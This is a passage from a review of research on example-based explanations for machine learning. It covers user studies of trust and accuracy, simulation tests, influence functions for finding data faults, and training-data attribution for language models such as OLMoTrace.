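
Researchers in case-based reasoning first asked whether cases would convince people. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) built a system that estimated drinkers' blood alcohol from similar earlier drinkers. Participants saw predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal limit, accompanied by a past case, a rule or no explanation, and rated how convincing each prediction was. They found predictions with cases significantly more convincing than those with rules.

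The system made its predictions from past cases, so those cases were a more faithful explanation than many later explanations. But convincing people is useful only when the prediction is right. A display that makes every prediction more convincing would do well on this test, but it would also make wrong predictions harder to reject.

In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) tried to make their explanations more candid. They added a text describing how differences between the example and the new case affected the prediction, and a measure of how likely the prediction was to be correct. In a preliminary evaluation, users' confidence depended on the system being right, and warnings of uncertainty seemed to reduce it. If these warnings came with the predictions most likely to be wrong, lower confidence was the right response, but a designer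 whose goal was to raise confidence would have removed the warnings.

*Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) also used the pub data, with 89 participants, most of whom had a background in science or technology. Each participant saw 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, and rated how good and how convincing the explanations were and how far they would trust the system in future. One display showed only the most similar past case. Another added the most similar case with the opposite outcome, so a drinker over the limit appeared beside one under it.

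The opposing case lowered ratings of convincingness and trust by about 0.3 points out of 5. The researchers had expected it to help people see where the first case stopped applying. According to Gates and colleagues, earlier work by Doyle and colleagues found that an opposing case was useful when people thought a recommendation was wrong but made little difference overall.

Half of the predictions were wrong, so people had good reason to be less convinced. A designer going by the ratings alone would have left out the opposing case. But in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with birds, images from rival classes helped people reject wrong predictions. Gates and colleagues didn't ask participants to decide whether each drinker was over the limit, so we don't know if the opposing case helped them do the same.

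People can also have good reasons to dislike case-based explanations. Dodge cites two experiments, by Binns and colleagues (2018) and Dodge and colleagues (2019), in which people judged the fairness of automated decisions about individuals. Both compared four styles of written explanation, and case-based explanations did worst. In the Binns study, the effect appeared mainly when the same person could compare several styles.

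Some participants in the later study objected that the program had compared a defendant with too few people. One complained that there were only 22 identical individuals and that little more than half of them had reoffended. This is a sensible criticism of the evidence, and a heatmap would not have given the participant these figures to criticise. The explanation let someone see how weak the grounds for the decision were, so its low rating does not mean that it failed.

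### Matching trust to accuracy

A better measure would count how often people trust right predictions and distrust wrong ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, measured this appropriate reliance, which they call appropriate trust. They also asked participants how comfortable they felt with each decision and how helpful the explanation was, so we can compare participants' feelings with their results.

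The 33 participants worked at the laboratory that ran the study. Each spent about three hours over two days deciding whether to accept a classifier's names for photographs of leaves from ten species. The classifier, a support vector machine, was right 71% of the time on its data and on 20 of the 27 leaves in each main set. The explanations showed related training examples, including some from other species that lay close to the new leaf. The researchers varied two things about the display:

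- Each training example appeared either as a photograph or as a chart of the 14 measurements that the classifier used, such as how elongated the leaf was.
- The examples appeared in a grid with one column per species, in a tree that branched from the new leaf towards other species, or in a web with lines between similar leaves.

Every display improved people's decisions compared with seeing the classifier's answer alone. With photographs, people made the right choice almost every time, far more often than with charts. This result is much better than those in most of the experiments on accuracy, partly because most people can match a leaf to a labelled photograph even though few can name it. Participants also learned after every leaf whether the classifier had been right, so they had many chances to correct their approach, whereas a doctor might wait months for that information or never get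 it.

The charts were closer to what the classifier had compared, since it never used the photographs directly, but they led to worse decisions. This was partly because the researchers had hidden the meaning of each measurement to keep the charts simple. The photographs also showed details that the classifier ignored but that helped people identify the leaf. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that participants could therefore make excellent decisions without learning much about how the classifier worked.

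People's opinions of the layouts were a poor guide to which layout helped them make good decisions. With photographs, all three layouts worked about equally well, though participants found the grid the most helpful. With charts, the tree led to better decisions than the grid, but most people preferred the grid and said it was the easiest to understand.

Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers measure appropriate trust and stop treating any increase in trust as a success. They write that if they had looked only for an increase, they would have counted people's growing willingness to follow wrong recommendations as a good result.

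### Preferring the display that catches fewer errors

Buçinca and colleagues found a sharper conflict between preference and performance in two larger online experiments. Both used the same photographs of food and the same simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time. Each participant saw four photographs of similar plates whose fat content the AI supposedly knew for half of the questions, and a list of the ingredients it had supposedly recognised for the other half. The researchers intended the photographs to make people infer a pattern from cases, and the list to make them apply a rule.

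In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer about each plate, a form of forward simulation. In the other, 102 people decided for themselves whether each plate was above a certain level of fat. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers and both kinds of explanation, and the rest had either the AI's answers without explanations or no AI.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
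| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding about the food** | | |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the examples when they had to predict the AI's answer, and the ingredients when they had to make a decision. So a company that tested its displays on the prediction task would have misjudged which one its users preferred for making decisions.

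In the decision task, people also trusted the ingredients more, although they caught far fewer of the AI's errors with them than with examples. The difference was 15 percentage points, but it applied only to the quarter of cases that the AI got wrong. On the other cases people did slightly worse with examples, and the overall difference in accuracy was not significant. Examples were still the better choice for someone who mainly wanted to catch errors. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so this is one of the better-supported findings about examples.

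Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal has to do with effort. To predict the AI's answer, people had to study the explanation, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding in that task. When deciding about the food, they could skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The researchers suspect that people did this more often with the ingredient lists, and that a list that looked hard to follow may have made the AI seem more competent. They didn't measure how long people looked at each explanation, so this is a guess.

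The 11 people who thought aloud were making decisions about the food, but eight of them preferred the examples, as people in the prediction task did. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that having to talk about the explanations made them pay more attention. The same may be true of Chen and colleagues' participants, who also thought aloud.

Many of the 11 also said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong advice more often when it came with examples. Some did not notice that the main plate differed from the four others, and some thought it was similar enough. The larger experiment had the opposite result, and with so few people this one may be due to chance. Still, it shows that people can be wrong about which display helps them catch errors.

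### What a rating can tell a designer

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied how ratings relate to performance across many kinds of explanation. They asked 286 people to answer commonsense questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual assistant that was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The case-based explanation consisted of three short earlier scenarios with their answers.

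At the end, participants completed a 30-item survey, with a maximum score of 210, on how well they understood and could use the explanations. They also rated their trust in the assistant and how kind, friendly and intelligent it seemed, which the researchers call social competence. The table gives the average scores for five of the eight groups.

| Explanation | Explainability | Trust | Social competence |
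|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | 172 | 66.2 | 39.5 |
| What would have changed the answer | 177 | 64.7 | 39.1 |
| Importance of each feature | 167 | 61.8 | 36.9 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 | 37.8 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 | 37.4 |

The group shown cases had the highest scores of all eight groups for trust and social competence, but the groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, in accuracy, or in how often people followed the assistant. The clearest result was that people found cases, like every other kind of explanation, easier to understand and use than probabilities.

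The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, and when the assistant was wrong, their explanation supported the wrong answer. No model had learned from the three scenarios. The study therefore measured how people respond to the form of a case-based explanation, and its results would be the same for a display unrelated to how a model worked.

People who rated the explanations highly also tended to trust the assistant, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between ratings and accuracy was only 0.15, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Even that small correlation may exist because doing well led participants to rate the explanations more highly, since they saw the correct answer and their running total after every question.

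Doctors who rate a display as confusing or tiresome are unlikely to look at it for long, and their comments can show a designer what to fix. Yang and colleagues' participants, for example, explained clearly why the web of leaves was hard to use. But they were wrong about which chart layout would serve them best, and a single score at the end of a session doesn't show how people reacted to the errors.

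Asking users to rate their trust in each prediction separately would help show whether examples make them trust the right ones. Suppose a doctor rates her trust in every prediction at 3.5 out of 5 when she sees no examples, and three quarters of the predictions are right. When she sees examples in display A, her ratings rise to 4 for right predictions and fall to 2.5 for wrong ones. With display B, they rise to 4 for all predictions. Her average rating is about 3.6 with A and 4 with B, so B would score higher in a survey of overall trust, although only A helps her see which predictions to doubt.

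In Ford and colleagues' experiments with digits, examples raised people's ratings of wrong labels and left their ratings of right ones about the same. The gap between the two shrank by roughly 0.2 points in each experiment, so people who saw examples distinguished right from wrong labels a little less sharply than people who didn't. This may have done them no harm, because anyone can read the digits.

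## Predicting what the model will do and finding faults in its data

If a doctor has learned from training examples how the classifier works, she should be able to predict its output for the next mole, even when that output is wrong. Forward simulation tests this, but it is hard to design a test that she can't pass just by knowing about moles.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

In the simplest version, a person sees a new input with its explanation and predicts the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still defines forward simulation this way. But many explanations reveal the output. If a nearest-neighbour classifier displays three moles from its training data, all labelled "malignant", anyone can work out its prediction without looking at the photographs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, list three earlier studies that gave people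 explanations of the same cases they were tested on.

Hase and Bansal tried to separate the effect of explanations from the effect of seeing examples. Their participants studied 16 cases with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the new cases again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, though seeing the 16 cases a second time might also have helped a little.

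They also made the model wrong on half of the test cases. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses for a mole, and a doctor is correct 95% of the time while the classifier is correct 90% of the time. If she assumes that the classifier always agrees with her, she will correctly predict 86% of its outputs without knowing anything about it. When half of its outputs are wrong, the same assumption correctly predicts 50% of them.

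In a variant called counterfactual simulation, the person sees a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of the case. The explanation can stay on the screen because it is for the original case. Hase and Bansal chose alterations that changed the output half the time, so repeating the original answer would be right only half the time.

### Film reviews and incomes

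The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted how neural networks would classify film-review sentences as positive or negative and census records by income. One of the five explanations came from a prototype model, which stores typical cases for each class and predicts the class of the case whose embedding is closest to the input's. The screen showed that case, the score for the class and up to six important features. Students therefore saw an example that the model used to make its prediction, but they also saw some feature attribution.

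Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted about 70% of outputs in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test. Prototypes lowered the first figure by 2.6 percentage points and raised the second by 9.5, each with a margin of error of about nine points. Only the second change was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons across all five methods. Two were significant, and chance alone would produce one on average, so the gain from prototypes is promising but far from certain.

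If the effect is real, memory may explain why it appeared in only one test. In the forward test, students had to remember what they had learned from 16 cases, which some found difficult. In the counterfactual test, they could see the prototype. The model had classified one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The closest stored case was another grudging compliment, and the display marked "but" and "funny" as important. The altered review kept both words, so a student could infer that the model would still classify it as positive. For another review, the display marked no important words and did not show why the stored case counted as similar.

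Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Their ratings did not predict whether they got the altered case right.

### Baseball pictures

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, tested how well 149 online participants could predict whether a classifier would label pictures as being about baseball. Everyone judged three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each one. From the second block on, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours on a two-dimensional map made from the network's embedding. The table gives the average number of correct predictions.

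| Group | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture alone throughout | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours from the second block | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The neighbours clearly helped, but the group that saw them scored only slightly higher than someone would have by always expecting the classifier to be right. The classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block, and people could label about 98% of the pictures correctly themselves, so this strategy would have scored close to 14. The group without neighbours scored lower than that because they kept expecting errors on the wrong pictures.

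People did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer, so they may have been counting the neighbours as votes. They saw neighbours of the same picture they were being tested on, an arrangement that Hase and Bansal avoided. A fourth block without neighbours would have shown whether people had learned anything they could use on their own.

The neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. The group that saw them labelled 98.9% of pictures correctly in the first block, but only about 93% in the other two. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had started to see the pictures somewhat as the classifier did. That might help in forward simulation, but it would do more harm than good for a doctor who is supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes.

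### Felt and measured understanding

Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *LEAFAGE*, measured how well people predicted a model and also how well they thought they understood it. Their model labelled houses as high or low in value. To choose examples for a new house, their method first finds the closest training house with the opposite prediction, which should lie near the boundary between the two classes. It then fits a simple linear model to training houses from both classes around that point, and ranks all the training houses by

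b(t) = |w·t − w·z| × d(t, z)

Here z is the new house, t is a training house, w holds the linear model's feature weights and d is ordinary distance. The first factor measures how differently the linear model scores the two houses. If only floor area affects the score, two houses of the same size count as alike, even if they differ in other ways. The second factor is meant to favour nearby houses, but it has no effect when the scores are identical, because the product is then zero. A very different house can therefore rank first.

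The 86 participants saw similar houses (up to five with the same prediction and five with the opposite one), a chart of feature importance, both, or neither. They then predicted the model's output for another, similar house. Scores for correct predictions appear to be out of 10, since people saw 40 houses across four displays.

| Display | "I understand how the prediction was made", out of 5 | Correct predictions |
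|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.66 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 8.56 |

Every explanation made people feel that they understood the model better, but feature importance made their predictions significantly worse, and the small gain from showing similar houses as examples could easily be due to chance. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the test was too easy. People already scored 8.4 without help, and because the test house resembled the one they had just seen, repeating the last answer would often have worked.

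### Choosing examples for what a learner will infer

People can also predict what a model will do by asking themselves what the right answer is. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) regards image tasks as less suitable for studying understanding because people bring strong intuitions to them. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) studied this habit in an experiment in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They call it belief projection, meaning that people assume the model sees what they see.

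Bayesian teaching treats an explanation as a lesson. The program simulates a learner and looks for the training examples most likely to lead that learner to the model's answer:

P(examples | y\*, d\*) ∝ f(y\* | d\*, examples)

Here d\* is the new image, y\* is the model's prediction for it, and f is the probability that the simulated learner makes the same prediction after seeing the examples. In the experiment, there were two possible categories and two examples of each, which gives

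f = p(d\* | pair from y\*) / [p(d\* | pair from y\*) + p(d\* | pair from the other category)]

Each p measures how plausible the learner finds it that the new image belongs to the same category as the pair. Suppose the model has labelled a photograph as a flagpole, and the alternative is a barn. If the learner gives the photograph 0.9 beside a pair of flagpoles and 0.1 beside a pair of barns, f is 0.9. If a different pair of barns looks more like the photograph and raises the second p to 0.6, f drops to 0.6. The researchers called a set of examples helpful if f was above 0.8. Each question had roughly 100 billion possible sets, so they searched only about a million of them.

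Their simulated learner was the same network as the model they were explaining, on the grounds that such networks label images much as people do. The rule doesn't measure influence, so it can choose a photograph that had no noticeable effect on the prediction. It also chooses examples that support the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. This makes sense when the task is to predict the model. But a doctor deciding whether to accept "malignant" would see the examples that best support that diagnosis, which is close to the persuasion that Liu and colleagues warned about.

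In the experiment, 631 online participants each saw 150 photographs and said which of two categories the model had chosen. The model was wrong on 100 of the photographs. The table compares people who saw no explanation with people who saw both helpful examples and heatmaps.

| Outputs predicted correctly | No explanation | Examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| When the model was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
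| When the model was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people expected the model to answer correctly in about two thirds of the cases it got wrong, most often with familiar categories. With explanations, they still did so in 56% of those cases. They projected their own beliefs onto the model less, but their predictions overall were only five percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. If both groups kept the same success rates on right and wrong outputs, explanations would make people's predictions less accurate overall for any model that was right more than about 64% of the time.

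Most of the improvement seems to have come from the heatmaps. Across all 15 versions of the display, adding examples made no significant difference, whether the model was right or wrong. Helpful examples worked better than random ones, but only when the model was right. They were most useful for unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier. Yang, Vong and colleagues think these examples helped people form a clearer idea of each category, which would mean people learned more about the categories than about the model.

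Even these results may overstate how much examples help, because the program used the model's answer to each photograph to choose the examples shown beside it. A participant could have picked whichever category's examples looked more like the photograph. Despite this possible clue, helpful examples made no clear difference on the photographs the model got wrong.

### From a wrong prediction to a fault in the data

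A developer may be able to use supporting examples even if she can't predict what the model will do at all. If the example that most supported a wrong prediction is mislabelled, she can correct the label and retrain the model. If the supporting examples are correctly labelled but look nothing like the new case, the clue is vaguer, and she has to work out what they have in common with it.

Koh and Liang give a case in which influential training examples made a fault in the data easy to find. They trained a simple model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four, and the model began to misclassify many of the children in the test data. Inspecting the model's parameters didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of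 the 127 features had larger parameters than the feature for being a child. But when they computed the influence of every training patient on one misclassified child, each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

Few faults will be this obvious. Koh and Liang planted this one themselves, and a developer who sees four children at the top of a list of 20,000 mostly adult patients will easily notice what they have in common.

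### Checking labels in order of suspicion

A developer can also look for wrong labels without waiting for a wrong prediction. The usual method ranks training examples by self-influence, which is the influence formula with the same example used as both the training example and the test example. It estimates how much worse the model would do on an example if it had been trained without it. The model would still classify a correctly labelled melanoma correctly because it has seen many others like it, but it fits a mislabelled one only because that example was in the training data, since few similar examples share its label. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) still recommends this ranking for deciding which labels to check first.

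Koh and Liang tested the idea on 4,147 emails after switching the "spam" or "not spam" labels of a random 10%. They simulated an inspector who checked the emails in order and corrected the wrong labels. The inspector found them faster when the emails were ranked by self-influence than when checking at random or starting with the emails that the model fitted worst. In a similar test on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues gave 10% of the images random labels and found over 80% of the wrong ones by checking the top 20% of the list. For every 1,000 images, that means checking 200 and finding at least 80 of about 100 errors, while checking 200 at random would find about 20.

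*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) instead starts from the model's wrong predictions on a small set of cases with trustworthy labels, and selects the training examples responsible for those errors. On the same collection of emails, it reports better results than self-influence.

These figures measure only the ranking, because the simulated inspector recognised every wrong label. A tired person would miss some and might "correct" a few labels that were right. Random errors are also the easiest kind to find. If a clinic had mislabelled many moles in the same way, those examples would support one another, and each would probably have low self-influence.

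### Patterns across the supporting examples

Training data can contain a misleading pattern even when every label is correct. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* looks for such a pattern in the data behind BERT, a language model trained here to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training pairs that most supported this prediction were on other topics. One consisted of the same sentence twice, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". In these pairs, the second sentence reused words from the first, so BERT may have relied on shared words rather than the meaning of the passive.

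For each test pair, the researchers fitted a curve relating the training pairs' influence to their share of repeated words. A U-shaped curve means repeated words are most common among the pairs with the strongest influence, positive or negative. The U was about five times as pronounced for test pairs written to contain repeated words as for ordinary ones (coefficients of roughly 0.0033 and 0.00065). When the researchers inserted "not" into the second sentence, the curve for repeated words flattened and the curve for negation became slightly U-shaped, so the method seems to track which pattern matters in a given case.

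They also tested whether the influence scores reflected the training examples' effect on the model. Removing the most supportive 10% of the training data and retraining lowered BERT's confidence in its predictions by 11.6 points on average, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. But they caution that a pattern among influential examples is "necessary" but "not sufficient" evidence that the model uses it. Other researchers had already suspected that BERT-like models rely on repeated words, so the study mostly confirmed a suspected fault rather than finding a new one. They did not test the method with users.

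### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who have no such suspicion. They trained image classifiers on data in which one class carried a planted cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class.

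When the input contained the cue, more of the faulty model's most influential training images contained it too, but without the cue in the input, a statistical test on the influential images could not distinguish the faulty model from a sound one. A developer would therefore have to choose an image containing the cue to discover it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some of them were warned about possible cues. The table shows the median answer, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

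| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw training examples gave the same lukewarm answer every time. Compared with people who saw only predictions, they were less favorable toward the faulty model, but without a warning they were also less favorable toward the sound model by the same amount. The only group to reject the faulty model had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a feature the user names in advance.

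A smaller study suggests why examples do so badly. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), nine graduate students tried to find cues planted in film reviews, such as a neutral adjective that appeared only in positive ones. They could also type in their own reviews and see how the model responded. They found 3.7% of the cues when shown only influential training reviews, 31.6% when shown highlighted words in the new review, and 47.0% when shown highlighted words in the influential reviews. Students shown only the influential reviews mostly gave up early, after trying about six inputs, compared with 22 and 29 for the other two displays.

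Only nine people took part, but the differences are large and have a plausible explanation. A long review contains hundreds of words, and nothing indicates which of them made it influential. This hidden similarity is a bigger problem for someone looking for a fault than for someone checking a single prediction. With short texts, examples alone can be enough to reveal a fault. The same researchers noticed that a model answering yes-or-no questions drew on training questions of the same form as the new one, "Is X the same as Y?". When they changed "the same as" to "different from", which should have reversed every answer, only 23% of the answers changed.

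In 2025, Bacha and George also highlighted parts of the training images. They argue that a list of influential images and a heatmap on the new image each leave out half of what a developer needs, and the students' results support this for text.

### Describing the whole training set

A few examples cannot show what is rare or missing in the training set. Three melanoma photographs may closely match the new mole, but they do not show that only 1% of the training photographs are of dark skin. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) instead tried describing the entire training set to users, including how the data was collected, who is in it, what it is suitable for and what problems it has.

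Twenty-seven people, from beginners to people with machine-learning experience, saw descriptions of the training data for four imagined systems. Two systems, one recommending bail decisions and the other recognising facial expressions, had descriptions with warning signs such as small samples and lopsided demographics. The other two, which assessed university applicants and identified speakers, had fairly balanced data. Median trust was 26.5 out of 42 for the systems with warning signs and 31.0 for the others, which were also rated fairer. Machine-learning experience made no significant difference.

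Some of this gap may be unrelated to the training data. The warning signs always appeared with the same two systems, and people might trust an automated bail decision less than speaker identification regardless of the training data. There was also no comparison group without a description. The interviews are better evidence that people used the content of the descriptions. Eighteen of the 27 interviewees named demographics as the most influential part, and one worked out that an admissions system trained mostly on Canadians might treat an applicant from India badly. Five, however, said they trusted the systems more just because the organisation had published a description.

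The participant who thought about Indian applicants used what was missing from a model's data to predict where it would fail. No list of supporting examples could have shown that gap. A summary would also have immediately exposed the fault in Koh and Liang's data by showing that four of the 20,000 patients were children. But a summary doesn't show which cases affected a particular prediction, and a single mislabelled mole can't be seen in the totals. It also covers only what somebody recorded. If nobody had noted which scanner took each chest X-ray, a table of patients by age and sex could look balanced even though every film from the portable scanner carried the mark.

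## Training examples as explanations of language model outputs

A doctor who asks a language model about a mole gets several paragraphs rather than a single label such as "malignant". The model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a separate prediction. The doctor therefore has no single label to compare with the labels of training examples. She might want to know where a statistic came from or why the answer sounds so certain, and different training documents may have influenced each.

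Language models are also trained on far too many documents to inspect. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Glancing at one document per second would take a century. The institute publishes this data, but most users of language models have no such access. As Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, commercial services don't disclose their training data. A company could still search its own data and show users the results, but outsiders couldn't check what it had left out.

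### Support from many documents

A fact in a response may not come from any particular document. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Wikipedia, and it got roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text covered well right. They then removed sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, or only one half if that name was fairly rare. A second model, trained on the remaining text, got only 261 of the 660 facts wrong. It presumably inferred or guessed the others from related text, though the filter may also have missed some sentences.

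For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, the researchers used influence functions to find the ten most influential sentences in the original data. Only 19% of these named both halves of the fact, and 66% named just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to a correction that favours very short sentences. A user checking where the model learned the capital of France would mostly see sentences that mention Paris or France but not both.

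Different parts of a response can also depend on different training examples. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked models a question and then asked for the probability that the answer was correct. They retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability, then compared how much each document influenced the stated probability. The documents about the question had more influence in only 44% of these comparisons for an OLMo model with 13 billion parameters, and in 59% for one with 7 billion. Documents that merely mention confidence may therefore do much to make an answer sound certain.

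Even if a document was influential, reading it may not reveal why. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a language model rated training examples of bad advice for qualities such as overconfidence and wrongness, but its ratings correlated only moderately with the examples' influence.

### Finding exact matches with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace doesn't estimate influence. It looks for passages in a response that also appear, word for word, in the training data. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI offered it on the public website where people can try OLMo models. It works in five steps:

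1. It finds every passage of the response that appears at least once in the training data. A passage can't run past the end of a sentence or contain part of a word, and the program drops any passage that lies inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the passages that are least likely to match by chance. To score a passage, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long passages and rare words give low scores. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the response, choosing those with the lowest scores.
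3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The formula compares each document with the user's question and the whole response.

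The first step uses an index, because reading all the training data would be far too slow. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the response, the program looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in this order. The longest match must be one of the two entries on either side, just as the nearest spellings to a misspelt word are on either side of where it would appear in a dictionary. With this index, the average response of 458 tokens took about 4.5 seconds.

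The user sees the response with the matching passages highlighted, next to a panel of documents. Brighter colours mark documents with higher relevance scores. Each document appears as an 80-token excerpt around the match, which the user can expand to 500 tokens. The user can click on a passage to see only the documents that contain it, or on a document to see which passages it matches. Most documents from the main training stage also come with the address of the original web page.

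### What a match can establish

A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but the model may have learned it from other documents. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the response, or as evidence or citations for it. The model could have learned a fact from documents that word it differently, which a search for exact matches can't find. It could also have put common words in an order that happens to occur somewhere among 4.6 trillion tokens. And when a passage occurs in hundreds of documents, the program picks ten at random, regardless of which ones affected the model.

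The first use the researchers suggest for OLMoTrace is fact-checking, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about evidence. In their example, the model writes that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace finds the same words in a web page. The user can then open the page and judge whether it is reliable. This is sensible if she treats the page as a lead, but the highlighting alone does not show whether the statement is true. A false sentence would match just as well if it appeared word for word on a page listing popular myths.

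Exact matching is better suited to showing that part of an output isn't new. In another example, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. It also found one step of the model's answer to a competition mathematics problem in the data from the last stage of training. A user who took that step as a sign of original reasoning would have good reason to reconsider, even without knowing which document the model learned it from.

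Liu, Blanton and colleagues evaluated the documents' relevance in 98 conversations from within the institute. One human expert scored the top five documents for each response from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a document on brain cancer symptoms would score 0, one on cancer in general 1, and one on a symptom of breast cancer 3. The first document for each response averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43.

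The expert scored an early version of OLMoTrace. The researchers then switched to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model whose scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the expert's, and used its scores to adjust the settings. In the final version, GPT-4o gave the first document shown an average score of 1.82. It scored 63% of first documents 2 or 3, and rated the rest as on the wrong topic or too general. The researchers did not test whether OLMoTrace helps users tell true statements from false ones, or whether users remember that a match isn't a citation.

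### Choosing a few examples from an influence ranking

Schoenegger and Roth start from an influence ranking and ask which few examples a user should see. The examples at the top are often outliers or near-copies of one another, as they are for image classifiers. To compare ways of choosing, the researchers developed a score that needs no retraining. It measures how well the gradients of the chosen examples, mixed together, can rebuild the gradient of the response:

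score = 10 log₁₀ ( E‖g‖² / E‖g − Σᵢ tᵢgᵢ‖² ), with every tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ tᵢ = 1

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the response, gᵢ is the gradient for chosen example i, tᵢ is that example's weight in the mixture, and E is the average over many responses. The weights can't be negative, so irrelevant examples can't cancel each other out. The weights also sum to one, so a user could read them as shares.

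Suppose each gradient has only two numbers and the response's gradient is (4, 2). The two chosen examples have gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4). The best weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which give a mixture of (3, 1) and leave an error of (1, 1). The squared length of the response's gradient is 20 and that of the error is 2. Their ratio is 10, which makes the score 10 decibels. A negative score means the mixture is further from the response's gradient than a row of zeros is.

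The researchers fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, on a public collection of instructions and answers, then tested them. For each of 1,000 test cases, they ranked 86,600 of these training examples and chose 1, 5, 10 or 25 from each ranking. The three ranking methods were DataInf, which uses gradients to approximate influence functions; LESS, which measures how similar the gradients are; and BM25, which does not use gradients.

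Their own selection rule considers only the top 100 examples in a ranking. It adds one example at a time, balancing a high rank against coverage, which is how well the chosen examples represent the rest of the 100. The table gives scores in decibels for ten chosen examples.

| How the ten examples were chosen | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
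| AIDE | −20.7 | −20.4 | 22.1 |
| Rank and coverage, balanced equally | −20.3 | −20.2 | 30.0 |
| At random from all the examples | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

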